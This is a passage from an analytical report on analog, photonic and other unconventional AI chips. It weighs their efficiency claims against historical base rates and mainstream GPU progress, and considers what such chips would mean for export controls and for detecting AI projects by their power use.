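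EUCLYD's figure is hard to judge because the company doesn't state the precision, and multiplying 16-bit numbers takes far more energy than multiplying four-bit ones. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020 and made on a 7-nanometre process, peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and draws up to 400 watts, or 2.6 picojoules per multiply-accumulate for the entire chip. If EUCLYD's figure is also a peak value for 16-bit numbers, its chip is less efficient than a six-year-old GPU. The comparison would be more favourable to EUCLYD if it measured the figure while running the language model, since GPUs seldom reach their peak. An A100 that drew full power but did only 40% of its maximum work would use 6.4 picojoules per multiply-accumulate.

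### Whether the rack could be 100 times as efficient

EUCLYD projects that the rack will produce 7.68 million tokens per second across many simultaneous users while drawing 125 kilowatts, or about 61 tokens per joule. The projection is for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that uses about 17 billion of its weights for each token. At that rate, the rack can use at most 0.96 picojoules per multiply-accumulate, including energy for memory and everything else.

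At 4.1 picojoules each, the multiply-accumulates alone would limit EUCLYD's rack to 14 tokens per joule. EUCLYD expects to get below 1 picojoule on a 2-nanometre process, which is roughly what its projection needs. But this leaves almost no energy for the rest of the rack, unless the 4.1 picojoules already include more than arithmetic.

The rack would not have unusually high computing power per watt either. Its peak of 1,024,000 trillion four-bit operations per second comes to about 8 trillion per watt. The Register's comparison with the T100 implies 23 to 47 trillion per watt for a Rubin GPU, although that leaves out the rest of Nvidia's rack. So most of a 100-fold gain would have to come from keeping the processors supplied with data. EUCLYD plans custom memory delivering 8,000 terabytes per second to each package, 1,000 times as much as the B200's, according to IO+'s *Euclyd promises an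 exascale token factory with minimal power draw* (2025). This could help enormously when a chip serves one user, but the 7.68 million tokens are for many users, whose requests a GPU can process in batches.

EUCLYD has also changed its baseline while still claiming a factor of 100. In September 2025, eeNews Europe reported its claim of 100 times as many tokens per joule as "today's leading inference alternatives". A year later, 凤凰网's *哲学家造芯片！扬言能效比英伟达Vera Rubin高100倍* (2026) gave the claim as up to 100 times the efficiency of Vera Rubin, a newer Nvidia generation. If Nvidia's chips improved between the two claims, the same design can't be 100 times as efficient as both baselines.

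Nvidia has reported over 1,000 tokens per second from Llama 4 Maverick, and Cerebras has reported 2,522, but those speeds are for a single user. IO+ rightly warned against comparing them with EUCLYD's total for a whole rack. In July 2026, IO+'s *Euclyd is all in to free AI from its power problem* (2026) still called EUCLYD's efficiency figure "just a projection".

EUCLYD has slipped behind its first schedule, though not by much for a chip start-up. NL Times reported that EUCLYD expected test chips by early 2026 and commercial sales in late 2027. The test chips arrived around September 2026, and customers will have to wait until 2028, according to TechRadar's *Tiny Dutch startup enlists Samsung as backer*. IO+ mentions possible early deliveries in 2027. Samsung has invested in the company as part of a €200 million funding round.

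### Why the founders think this time is different

Electricity is central to all three companies' plans. According to IO+, the International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use to more than double by 2030, and that of AI workloads to quadruple. A data centre that can't get more power can sell more answers only by producing more per kilowatt-hour. That could give its owner a reason to tolerate a new chip's poor software or high price, a reason that buyers of neural-network computers in the 1990s didn't have.

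The market is also far larger. Kastrup and his investors expect most AI hardware to be used for running models rather than training them. EUCLYD wants to sell complete racks to companies that run AI on their own premises and to license its designs to other chipmakers. Investors are willing to fund companies before there is a product. Unconventional AI has raised $475 million, about one and a half times what Mythic raised in total.

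Conventional chips may now be easier to catch up with. The Register says designers are trying alternatives partly because of the slowdown of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on each chip. Kastrup's company also argues that GPUs waste energy moving data because engineers first designed them for graphics. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because Nvidia has spent years adapting its GPUs to AI.

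The founders can also point out that most leading models now use transformers, so a chip that is very good only at multiplying matrices can be useful for many of them. This helps Neurophos most. EUCLYD is more cautious and advertises a programmable chip because AI models change quickly. Unconventional AI can't rely on existing models, since oscillators need new ones. Wang and Achour are optimistic for a different reason. The usual image generators already work by solving differential equations step by step, and oscillators follow differential equations naturally, so software for images, at least, has moved closer to what analog hardware does.

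### Where each chip would leave the controls

An oscillator chip would be the hardest of the three to control, if it worked. Ring oscillators use ordinary transistors, and laboratories have built oscillator chips at 28 and 65 nanometres, so a country might not need advanced machines to make them. The export formula would also fit badly, because oscillators don't perform separate multiply-accumulates that a regulator could count. But Un-0 generates tiny pictures, and a state that wants frontier AI would first have to find a way to run or train large language models on oscillators.

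EUCLYD's chip would fit the definitions in compute rules with almost no difficulty. By the company's figures, each package would have a TPP of 128,000, eight times the H100's. The first chip uses Samsung's 8-nanometre process, which doesn't require EUV machines, so a country with good older equipment might be able to copy it, but its reported efficiency is unremarkable. A 2-nanometre version would need EUV machines.

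If Neurophos or EUCLYD achieved the efficiency it promises, a large AI project would be harder to spot from its power use, but governments could still trace the T100's memory or Samsung's deliveries.

| Company | Claim | Evidence so far | Baseline | Date | Possible way round the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconventional AI | Up to 1,000 times less energy | Un-0, a software simulation that makes small images | Conventional computing, no specific chip | No chip when Un-0 came out in June 2026 | Older factories; operations that are hard to count |
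| Neurophos | 470,000 trillion four-bit operations per second at 1 to 2 kilowatts | Company projections | Nvidia Rubin, about 10 times slower | Around 2028 | Lower power use, but it needs controlled memory |
| EUCLYD, first chip | 4.1 picojoules per multiply-accumulate | Company measurement; a language model ran on several chips | None given, and no precision | Announced December 2026 | Made without EUV, but no clear gain in efficiency |
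| EUCLYD, rack | 100 times better energy use and cost per token | Modelled on Llama 4 Maverick | "Leading alternatives", later Vera Rubin | 2028 | Lower power use, but it depends on an advanced factory |

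## What the record says about the chance of success

Unconventional AI, Neurophos and EUCLYD may have good reasons for confidence, but many of their predecessors did too. One way to judge their chances is to count how often similar claims came true. The result depends a good deal on which chips we count and what qualifies as success, so we should settle both first.

### Which chips to count

The reference class is analog, neuromorphic and photonic hardware for neural networks that was announced before 2019 and publicly described as at least ten times better than mainstream hardware on some measure. The cut-off gives each design about eight years to succeed, which is how long Mythic took from its founding to its first product. For now, the class excludes ordinary digital accelerators.

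A chip can succeed in at least three senses. It has shipped if ordinary customers can buy it. It has kept a system-level gain if it was still ten times better on some complete task. It has taken a material share if it made up at least 1% of the AI computing capacity sold in any year.

The older machines in this class are the hardest to trace. Besides BPD's optical computer, Computer Architecture Today mentions optical machines from Caltech, Hughes, Mitsubishi and Tokyo University that stored patterns as holograms, but it doesn't say how fast they were or what happened to them.

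| System | Type | Tenfold claim | Shipped | Kept a tenfold gain on a complete task | Material share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel ETANN | Analog | Likely | Yes | No evidence | No |
| Bell Laboratories ANNA | Partly analog | Likely | No, laboratory board | Unclear | No |
| BPD optical computer | Photonic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Optical machines from Caltech, Hughes, Mitsubishi and Tokyo (four) | Photonic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
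| SpiNNaker | Neuromorphic | Unknown | Research use | Unclear | No |
| BrainScaleS | Neuromorphic | Unknown | Research use | Unclear | No |
| IBM TrueNorth | Neuromorphic | Yes | Research use | Little evidence | No |
| Intel Loihi | Neuromorphic | Yes | Research use | Yes, on some small tasks | No |
| Mythic | Analog | Yes | Yes | No, two- to fourfold on paper | No |
| Lightmatter processor | Photonic | Likely | No, sells optical links | No product | No |

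Of these 13 systems, two went on sale, one kept a tenfold gain, and none took a material share. Share is the easiest column to fill in, even for machines whose fate is unknown. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, Nvidia had over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. The other four large designers (Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) also make digital chips. ETANN may briefly have had a noticeable share of the tiny market for neural-network chips in the early 1990s, when hardly anyone sold them, but most neural networks ran on ordinary computers.

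The table is weak because only TrueNorth, Loihi and Mythic have a clearly documented claim of a tenfold lead or more. It includes the others because people seldom build a special computer just to be twice as fast, which is a plausible reason but doesn't prove that anyone claimed a tenfold lead for them.

### What a run of failures can support

Suppose a fuller search turned up 20 members of the class, none of which took a material share. It would be wrong to conclude that the next one has no chance. Laplace's rule of succession is a common way to avoid that mistake. It assumes that, before seeing any results, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ independent tries, the estimated chance for the next try is

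$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

With no successes in 20 tries, this is 1/22, or about 4.5%. The true rate could be higher. If it were 14%, the chance of 20 failures in a row would still be about 5%, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. So 14% is roughly the 95% upper bound.

| What counts as success | Successes and tries | Laplace estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material share, documented claims only | 0 of 3 | 20% | 63% |
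| Material share, everything in the table | 0 of 13 | 6.7% | 21% |
| Material share, an assumed fuller list | 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 14% |
| Tenfold gain on a complete task | 1 of 13 | 13% | 32% |
| On sale to ordinary customers | 2 of 13 | 20% | 41% |

The three documented cases alone support almost no conclusion, since even with a 50% success rate, all three would fail one time in eight. Even the longer lists are consistent with a success rate anywhere from just above zero to about 20%.

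Laplace's rule also gives newcomers a rather high chance of success. With no earlier attempts on record, the chance is one half, and few investors would put the odds that high for a new kind of processor.

### Why the count is weaker than it seems

The calculation treats every chip as a separate test, but many of these chips failed for the same reasons. In the 1990s, all the specialized hardware suffered from small networks and a small market, so seven machines from that decade provide much less evidence than seven unrelated failures would. The 13 systems fall roughly into three groups, which are the machines of the 1980s and 1990s, the spiking systems, and the start-ups of the late 2010s. If each group counts as one try, the Laplace estimate rises to 20% and the upper bound to 63%, the same figures as for three documented cases.

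The list is also incomplete, probably in a way that makes the record look better than it was, because people forget failures more easily than successes. If a search of old records found 37 more failures, the 0 of 13 would become 0 of 50 and the estimate would fall to 1.9%. Surveys of current products don't help much. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 120 commercial accelerators and systems. It labels five of them analog, from Mythic, AIStorm and Aspinity, and none photonic or spiking. But it omits research chips and products that are no longer on sale, so a success rate calculated from it would count mostly survivors. An earlier edition, *AI and ML Accelerator Survey and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2022), plotted some neuromorphic, photonic and resistive-memory chips.

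Such a search would need to consider each project's purpose. *A Survey of Neuromorphic Computing and Neural Networks in Hardware* (Schuman, Potok and colleagues, 2017) reviewed more than 3,000 papers and reported that most researchers do not expect neuromorphic systems to replace ordinary computers. Designers mostly wanted parallel processing and speed at first, and low power later. SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS arguably don't belong in the table because they are brain simulators, but removing them only raises the estimate from 6.7% to 7.7%.

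Adding digital challengers makes more difference. The earlier chapters of this history include five: CNAPS, SYNAPSE-1, the TPU, Groq and Cerebras. Groq and Cerebras started in 2016, but their chips appeared too late for a strict cut-off. The TPU clearly took a material share, since Google ships the second-largest volume of AI chips. Cerebras hasn't yet. Its 2025 revenue of $510 million was about 0.26% of the roughly $196 billion spent that year on chips tracked by Epoch AI. Groq's design is now part of Nvidia's range, so its share is hard to separate from Nvidia's.

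Adding these five digital cases makes the record one success in 18, which gives an estimated 10% chance of success, with an upper bound of 24%. The five alone give 29%, but that is too high as a general rate, since the TPU, Groq and Cerebras are in this history because they did well. Reuther and colleagues list dozens of other digital designs, most of them from companies with no noticeable market share.

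The narrow class seems the better starting point for a photonic or analog chip, because these chips have problems with conversion, noise and retraining that the digital designs did not have. The digital class is the right one for EUCLYD.

### The success that no list would have included

The biggest change in AI hardware so far came from GPUs, which Nvidia and its competitors sold for video games and researchers began using for neural networks in the 2000s. A list drawn up in 2005 of neural-network chips promoted with bold claims would have included no GPUs. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) reports that in 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

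Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for about three decades. Most of the methods existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to them. Anyone who judged neural networks by their commercial record in 2005 would have been too pessimistic, because that record mostly reflected a lack of suitable hardware, which was about to become available.

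This is a good objection to relying on base rates, but its strength depends on whether the same thing is happening to unconventional chips now. Small networks were the obstacle in the 1990s. That obstacle had largely gone by the time TrueNorth and Mythic's chips appeared, yet those chips still had trouble. Other obstacles must therefore have remained, including limited on-chip memory, the overhead of conversion and the need to adapt every model to the chip.

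Hooker also uses the "Anna Karenina principle" to explain why solving one problem is seldom enough. Under this principle, any one of several things going wrong can prevent success. GPUs were good at parallel arithmetic, but they were also cheap, widely available and already in mass production.

### From a successful chip to a genuine break

A genuine break takes more than commercial success. If $p_s$ is the chance of success, $p_m$ the chance that a successful chip can handle frontier-scale models, and $p_f$ the chance that a chip which does both avoids controlled manufacturing, then the chance of a genuine break is

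$$p_s \times p_m \times p_f.$$

The record provides a rough value only for $p_s$. The other numbers below are illustrations.

| | Success | Handles frontier models | Avoids controlled manufacturing | Genuine break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical example | 4.5% | 30% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Generous example | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |

A chip that took a material share of AI computing would very likely be able to run large models, so 30% may be too low for that step. But it would probably be made by TSMC or Samsung, as the successful digital chips are, which makes the last step less likely. A state could also skip the commercial step by funding a chip that has no other buyers. The 13% rate of keeping a tenfold gain might then be a better starting estimate than market share, though the only example, Loihi, kept its gain on tasks that have little to do with frontier AI.

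These figures are for a single chip, but governments would have a problem if any chip succeeded. If 20 independent challengers each have a 0.4% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 8%. If each has a 5% chance, it is 64%. The 64% figure is too high, because the generous example assumed that chips tend to fail together, so their chances are not independent. Still, a regulator can reasonably dismiss most individual announcements while taking the whole field seriously.

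### How fast mainstream chips are improving

A challenger also has to beat the chips on sale when it arrives. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the most widely quoted rate of improvement in energy efficiency, a doubling about every two years. Other estimates are somewhat lower. Epoch AI's overview of November 2026 repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean 29% a year, so one of the two figures must be wrong. It also reports that Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older analysis, found a doubling time of 3.0 years for GPUs used in machine learning, or 26% a year.

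Performance per dollar has recently improved faster. Epoch AI calculated that it rose 49% a year across the AI chips bought between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI measured performance as TPP, the score used in export controls, so a chip gained nothing by switching to shorter numbers at proportionally higher speed. The calculation uses peak speeds and leaves out servers and networking.

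Counting every operation equally can give much higher rates of improvement. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, reported a 1,250-fold gain in the efficiency of Nvidia's chips over 12 years, or 81% a year, in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024). AMD expects a 20-fold gain in computation per watt between 2024 and 2030, according to DataCenterNews, which would be about 65% a year.

### Where the gains came from

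Dally also broke down the 5,000-fold gain in single-chip speed over the same 12 years. The largest factor, about 32, came from using less precise numbers. Nvidia's chips went from 32-bit to four-bit arithmetic, and shorter numbers need much smaller multipliers.

More complex instructions contributed a gain of about 12.5 times. In Dally's example, one half-precision multiply-add uses 1.5 picojoules, but fetching and decoding the instruction and collecting its inputs use another 30, or 20 times as much. A matrix instruction uses the same 30 picojoules for these steps but does a whole block of multiply-adds, which reduces the overhead to between 16 and 22%.

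Moving from 28-nanometre to four-nanometre manufacturing contributed only about a threefold gain. Larger dies, with the help of packaging, doubled the speed. The B200 consists of two dies, each as large as a factory can print, joined so closely that they work as one GPU. The added area makes a chip faster but doesn't by itself save energy. The last doubling came from sparsity, a feature that skips some of the zeros in a network. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) says that nobody used the original version, because developers had to prune and retrain their models first. So some of the gains advertised for mainstream chips weren't achieved in practice either.

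If lower precision accounts for a factor of 32 in the 1,250-fold efficiency gain, the remaining gain is about 39-fold, or 36% a year, which is close to Epoch AI's 40%. Under Epoch AI's rule of thumb that halving the precision doubles the speed, lower precision would account for only a factor of eight, and everything else for 52% a year.

Lower-precision arithmetic hurt challengers by making GPUs faster and by taking away some of the advantage of analog hardware, whose designers had always argued that neural networks don't need exact numbers. Dally describes a small digital test chip, made on a 5-nanometre process, that reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt with four-bit numbers. Mythic, which makes analog chips, claimed 120 trillion in 2025. The test chip needed a very low voltage and inputs that were half zeros to reach its figure, but Mythic's figure also seems to leave out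 most of the chip.

Epoch AI thinks developers had captured most of the easy gains from shorter number formats by 2025, since a four-bit number can't get much shorter. Nvidia's Rubin can store weights in slightly more than three bits each, but it converts them to eight bits before multiplying. Dally still expects about another tenfold improvement from sparsity, number formats and data movement together.

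Optical links have helped mainly with networking. In an ordinary data-centre switch, electrical signals cross a circuit board to a separate plug-in module, which turns them into light. Nvidia now puts the optical parts beside the switch chip. It says this cuts the signal loss from 22 decibels to about four, so that roughly 40% of the signal's power arrives instead of less than 1%, and makes the links 3.5 times as power-efficient. The proportional saving for a whole switch is smaller, with Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s First Co-Packaged Optics Switch Lands at Lambda* giving 3.95 kilowatts instead of 7.0. A rack of 72 GPUs uses more than 100 kilowatts, so saving 3 kilowatts per rack is a saving of less than 3%.

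### What a 100-fold lead is worth after four years

The shrinking-lead formula from the 1990s cases applies here with newer rates. Suppose a challenger announces a 100-fold lead today and ships the same design four years later.

| Yearly gain of mainstream chips | Basis | Lead left after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | Epoch AI's older energy trend | 40 |
| 40% | Epoch AI's usual energy trend | 26 |
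| 49% | Epoch AI, performance for the money | 20 |
| 65% | AMD's projection | 14 |
| 81% | Dally, counting lower precision | 9 |
| 100% | Doubling every year | 6 |

The third row applies to claims about cost, and the others apply to claims about energy. Using the 81% row is fair only if the challenger's lead comes from comparing low-precision arithmetic with high-precision arithmetic.

If competing chips improve by 40% a year and the new chip doesn't improve, a 100-fold lead falls to 26-fold after four years and nearly sevenfold after eight. Delay alone therefore still leaves a very large advantage, whereas a tenfold lead falls to 2.6-fold in the first four years. Large claimed leads have usually shrunk because they covered only part of the work, rather than because of delay.

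The same problem exists at the scale of a data centre. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs account for about 40% of the power that AI data centres use. If a new chip did the GPU's job with 26 times less energy and everything else stayed the same, the data centre would become only 1.6 times as efficient, and a 100-fold chip would do hardly better. The gain would be larger in practice, because cooler chips need less cooling and smaller power supplies. If half of the other 60% shrank in proportion to the chips' energy use, the data centre would become about three times as efficient. To get much more from the 26-fold chip, its maker would have to replace the servers and networks as well, which may be why EUCLYD is designing a whole rack.

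New mainstream products can also bring large improvements. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported that Nvidia's Rubin system produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the earlier GB200 at about 150 tokens per second per user. Ibarra and colleagues, who had not independently verified CoreWeave's data, point out that the GB200 was running software from 2025. Against the newer GB300 with software from July 2026, Rubin's advantage was about twofold at lower speeds and fourfold at around 200 tokens per second. Nvidia also claims an improvement of up to 30-fold on another test, but that claim still awaits outside review, so its headline figures call for the same caution as a start-up's.

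A twofold to fourfold improvement in Nvidia's GPUs would remove half to three-quarters of a challenger's lead in one generation. Software can also improve GPUs that customers already own, so a start-up that compares its planned chip with last year's benchmark may be behind before Nvidia ships a new chip.

### Whether this time is different

The slowdown in transistor scaling helps challengers, but less than founders suggest, because better manufacturing contributed only about a factor of three to Dally's 5,000-fold gain. GPUs improved mainly because engineers redesigned them for neural networks. A better reason to expect mainstream progress to slow seems to be that the easy gains from lower numerical precision have run out.

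Energy limits are also a real change. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. It is uncertain how many owners are short enough of power to try an unfamiliar chip, and Epoch AI's researchers have argued that power is less of a bottleneck for American AI companies than most people think.

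The best argument for optimism may be that the workload is now huge and fairly uniform. Hooker says hardware makes economic sense only if its use lasts more than three years, and she calls matrix multiplication a safe bet. Reuther and colleagues say generative AI has shifted the work from multiplying matrices by matrices towards multiplying matrices by vectors, which involves less arithmetic for each number fetched. This suits in-memory computing very well, at least for models small enough to fit on the chip. But Groq and Cerebras have already exploited the same opportunity with digital chips.

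Uniformity also puts unusual chips at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent more than a decade choosing models that run well on GPUs. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a type of computer vision model that worked reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. If oscillators are good at some kind of model that GPUs handle poorly, few people have had a reason to develop that model. This possibility is a reason to fund research, but it also means an oscillator chip would start years behind in software and in knowledge about training.

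Money is less of an obstacle than it was in the 1990s, when one failed chip could put a small company out of business. Hooker puts the cost of a new chip at $30 million to $80 million and its development time at two to three years, so Unconventional AI could pay for several attempts with its $475 million. But mainstream budgets have grown much more. Even a 1% share of the 2025 market, measured by spending, would have required sales of about $2 billion.

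Memory is probably the hardest remaining obstacle. It makes up nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a challenger that needed the same memory and got everything else free would cut component costs by only about a third. Mainstream designers are also concentrating on memory, and Rubin has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of the previous generation. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, a measure that includes memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for eight-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Mainstream capacity is therefore growing fastest in the market that most challengers want to enter.

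Software remains difficult even for Nvidia. Ibarra and colleagues say that low-level programs for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, did not run on Blackwell, so engineers had to rewrite them. Rubin can reuse Blackwell's programs, which should save its customers a lot of work. A start-up with a new kind of processor has to do this rewriting with far fewer people, and its customers have to believe that the company will still exist when the work is done.

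Conditions are better than in the 1990s, mostly for digital designs that move less data. They are only slightly better for analog and photonic processors, whose makers must solve the memory problem as well as problems specific to their own technology. Any one of them therefore seems to have a few percent chance of taking a significant share of AI computing, though this estimate has a wide margin of error.

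A new chip has less to beat in a country under export controls. In Epoch AI's data, the H20, a weakened GPU that Nvidia made for China, provided about a seventh as much performance per dollar as the GB300. However, Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Huawei also makes AI chips there. A Chinese laboratory that can get smuggled or Huawei chips has less reason to wait for an analog processor.

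## Which signs would show a genuine break

A chip with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being a genuine break can look much more promising after a single good test. How much more depends on how often a chip that leads nowhere would pass the same test. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{break})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{no break})}.$$

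If a new chip has a 1% chance of being a genuine break, the odds are 1 to 99. A press release promising a 1,000-fold gain barely changes those odds, because the makers of failed chips issued similar releases. A sign that is 20 times as common among genuine breaks as among other challengers raises the odds to 20 to 99, or a chance of about 17%.

Nobody can measure these ratios, because there hasn't been a genuine break yet. The ratios below are rough judgements based on how many of the earlier chips showed each sign or could have shown it. The warning is the likely time between the sign and when a developer could have enough of the chips for a frontier project.

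| Sign | Ratio | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| A large language model trained on the chip | 20 | 1 to 2 years |
| Volume production on a mature process | 15 | Months |
| A volume order that an AI developer pays for | 10 | 1 to 2 years |
| A large language model run on the chip | 6 | 2 to 3 years |
| A big lead in energy use for the whole system | 5 | 2 to 4 years |
| A big lead over the current mainstream chip at equal accuracy | 4 | 2 to 4 years |
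| Several independent suppliers | 3 | Almost none |
| Outside measurement of a real chip | 2 | 3 to 5 years |
| Existing models run without changes | 2 | 2 to 4 years |
| No high-bandwidth memory | 1.2 | 3 to 5 years |

The most convincing signs tend to come late. The likelihood ratios for two signs can be multiplied only when the signs carry separate information. Training a large model on the chip and producing the chip in volume on a mature process meet that condition, and together they would raise the probability of a genuine break from 1% to about 75%. Training a large model and running one overlap too much to be counted separately.

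Technical success alone can't show that a chip escapes compute governance. Google's TPU trains large models and has paying customers, but TSMC makes it in its advanced factories, so governments can still control it.

### Training and running a large model

Training is the hardest test because a chip has to update its weights constantly, keep small corrections from being lost in noise, and exchange results with thousands of other chips. None of the analog, neuromorphic or photonic systems counted earlier is known to have trained a large language model.

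The most likely false positive is a small model. Anatrix's training test used a transformer with 2.72 million weights. At 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb, training a model of that size takes about $9 \times 10^{14}$ operations, roughly one ten-billionth of the EU's threshold. A better test would be a training run of $10^{24}$ operations, the level above which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. Readers should also check that GPUs didn't do most of the training, and that the chip wasn't a software simulation, as it was for Un-0.

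Running a large model is easier than training one, and NorthPole has already run a model with eight billion weights without weakening any controls. A convincing test would use a model with hundreds of billions of weights, with the new chip doing most of the computation. Q.ANT's demonstration with an AMD GPU would be a false positive. A state that already has a capable model may only need to run it, so this sign deserves attention even before anyone has shown that a new chip can train a large model.

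### Measurements that can mislead

Independent tests give the earliest useful warning of a genuine break, but many unsuccessful designs would pass them. TrueNorth and Loihi both worked, but not on large models. Kashif and colleagues favour NeuroBench, a set of tests with open code that reports accuracy, delay and energy together. Its tasks include recognising digits, reading gestures from event-based cameras and predicting signals, so a chip could do very well on all of them and still be useless for a large language model.

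A fair comparison with a mainstream chip holds the model, accuracy and response time constant, and lets each chip use the number format and batch size that suit it. NorthPole's 73-fold lead over the H100 came from a test with unequal batch sizes and precision. The calculation also appears to have used the H100's full rated power of 700 watts, although a GPU serving one user probably draws less. Comparing a new chip with an outdated GPU can also produce a false positive, as Mythic's comparison with Nvidia's Xavier did.

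The simplest way to measure energy efficiency is to meter the whole installation's energy use and divide it by the number of useful answers. The test has to run long enough, because an analog chip that needs recalibrating whenever the temperature changes might look excellent for ten minutes and much worse over a week. A short test can also leave out the energy needed to load the weights.

### Orders, software and factories

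A developer that pays for tens of thousands of chips has usually tried them on its own models first, so the order is evidence of results that outsiders can't see. Letters of intent don't count, and neither do purchases by the chipmaker's own investors. A second order after a year of use would be more convincing than the first. Orders are weaker evidence in China, where a laboratory might buy a poor chip because it can't get a better one, and a secret state project would place no public order.

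A software demonstration is a weak sign because the company's engineers may have spent months preparing the one model shown, or passed the difficult operations to an ordinary processor. A better test would be to have an outside programmer run a model that the chipmaker has never seen. Lightmatter's processor ran unmodified transformers, but the company still chose to sell optical links.

Volume production on a mature process is the sign that matters most for governance, provided the chip performs well enough for frontier AI. A factory could make millions of 40-nanometre analog chips for cameras without affecting frontier AI. A chip like Mythic's Vanguard, which pairs an old analog die with a 5-nanometre digital one, wouldn't count either, because it still needs an advanced process.

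The warning is short because 100,000 chips are a small order for a factory. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly 145 chips of 400 square millimetres. If half of them worked, 100,000 working chips would take about 1,400 wafers. A large factory finishes that many in a few days, though each wafer takes weeks or months to process. A design with little memory per chip would need far more chips.

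A chip's lack of high-bandwidth memory means little unless the chip also runs a large model at a competitive speed, since Loihi, NorthPole and Mythic's M1 all do without this memory. A design may also replace it with another scarce part, such as the custom memory that EUCLYD plans. Inspectors could find an oscillator chip harder to recognise, because the draft treaty's commentary suggests identifying AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and matrix-multiplication circuits, and it might have neither.

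The number of suppliers is easy to overstate, because several brands may share one factory and a licence may sit unused. Microchip says the ten largest contract chipmakers have licences for the flash technology that Mythic will use, but that doesn't mean ten companies make AI chips with it. For comparison, Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories worldwide for chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Regulators can deal with a few new suppliers, but dozens in several countries would be harder to regulate.

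### What a hundredfold gain would hide

Suppose a project uses 100,000 accelerators that draw 1 kilowatt each, or 100 megawatts in total. A tenfold gain in system-level energy efficiency would reduce the power needed for the same work to 10 megawatts, and a hundredfold gain would reduce it to 1 megawatt.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, mainly because of cooling. A 10-megawatt data centre fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so towers beside a small building stand out. A 1-megawatt data centre needs only air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets.

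The 10-megawatt figure rests on one small study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size but missed all four below it. An intelligence agency might do better, but a state trying to hide a project could disguise the cooling or generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that some aircraft carriers have reactors producing up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

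A smaller facility is also harder to identify because more data centres resemble it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If inspectors wrongly suspected 1% of the sites they checked, they would have five false alarms among 500 sites and 100 among 10,000. The 1% is an assumption because, as Ansari notes, nobody has published a false-positive rate for detecting AI training by its power use.

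Mainstream chips would eventually become efficient enough to hide the same project. If their efficiency improves by 40% each year, they reach a tenfold gain in about seven years and a hundredfold gain in about 14. A new chip makes a difference to inspectors only if it reaches those gains well before mainstream chips do. A developer who can buy mainstream chips also has no reason to switch unless the new chip is still ahead when it arrives.

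Growing demand for compute makes a project harder to hide. Ansari estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months, or quadruples each year. A rival who wants to keep up with the frontier must increase its compute at the same rate. But the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability is falling by about a factor of three a year, according to an estimate in the draft treaty. The table shows the power a project would need with a chip that is 100 times as efficient as today's and doesn't improve afterwards.

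| What the project is trying to do | Today | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a frontier that grows fourfold a year | 1 MW | 16 MW | 256 MW |
| Match a frontier that doubles each year | 1 MW | 4 MW | 16 MW |
| Reach today's frontier capability | 1 MW | 0.1 MW | 0.01 MW |

So a hundredfold gain would hide a project at the fast-growing frontier for less than two years. A project that aims only for today's capability becomes easier to hide every year, even without an exotic chip. With ordinary chips that improve by 40% a year and the same threefold yearly gain from software, its power use would fall from 100 megawatts to about 0.3 megawatts in four years. If those trends continue, better software threatens detection by power use more than analog or photonic hardware does.

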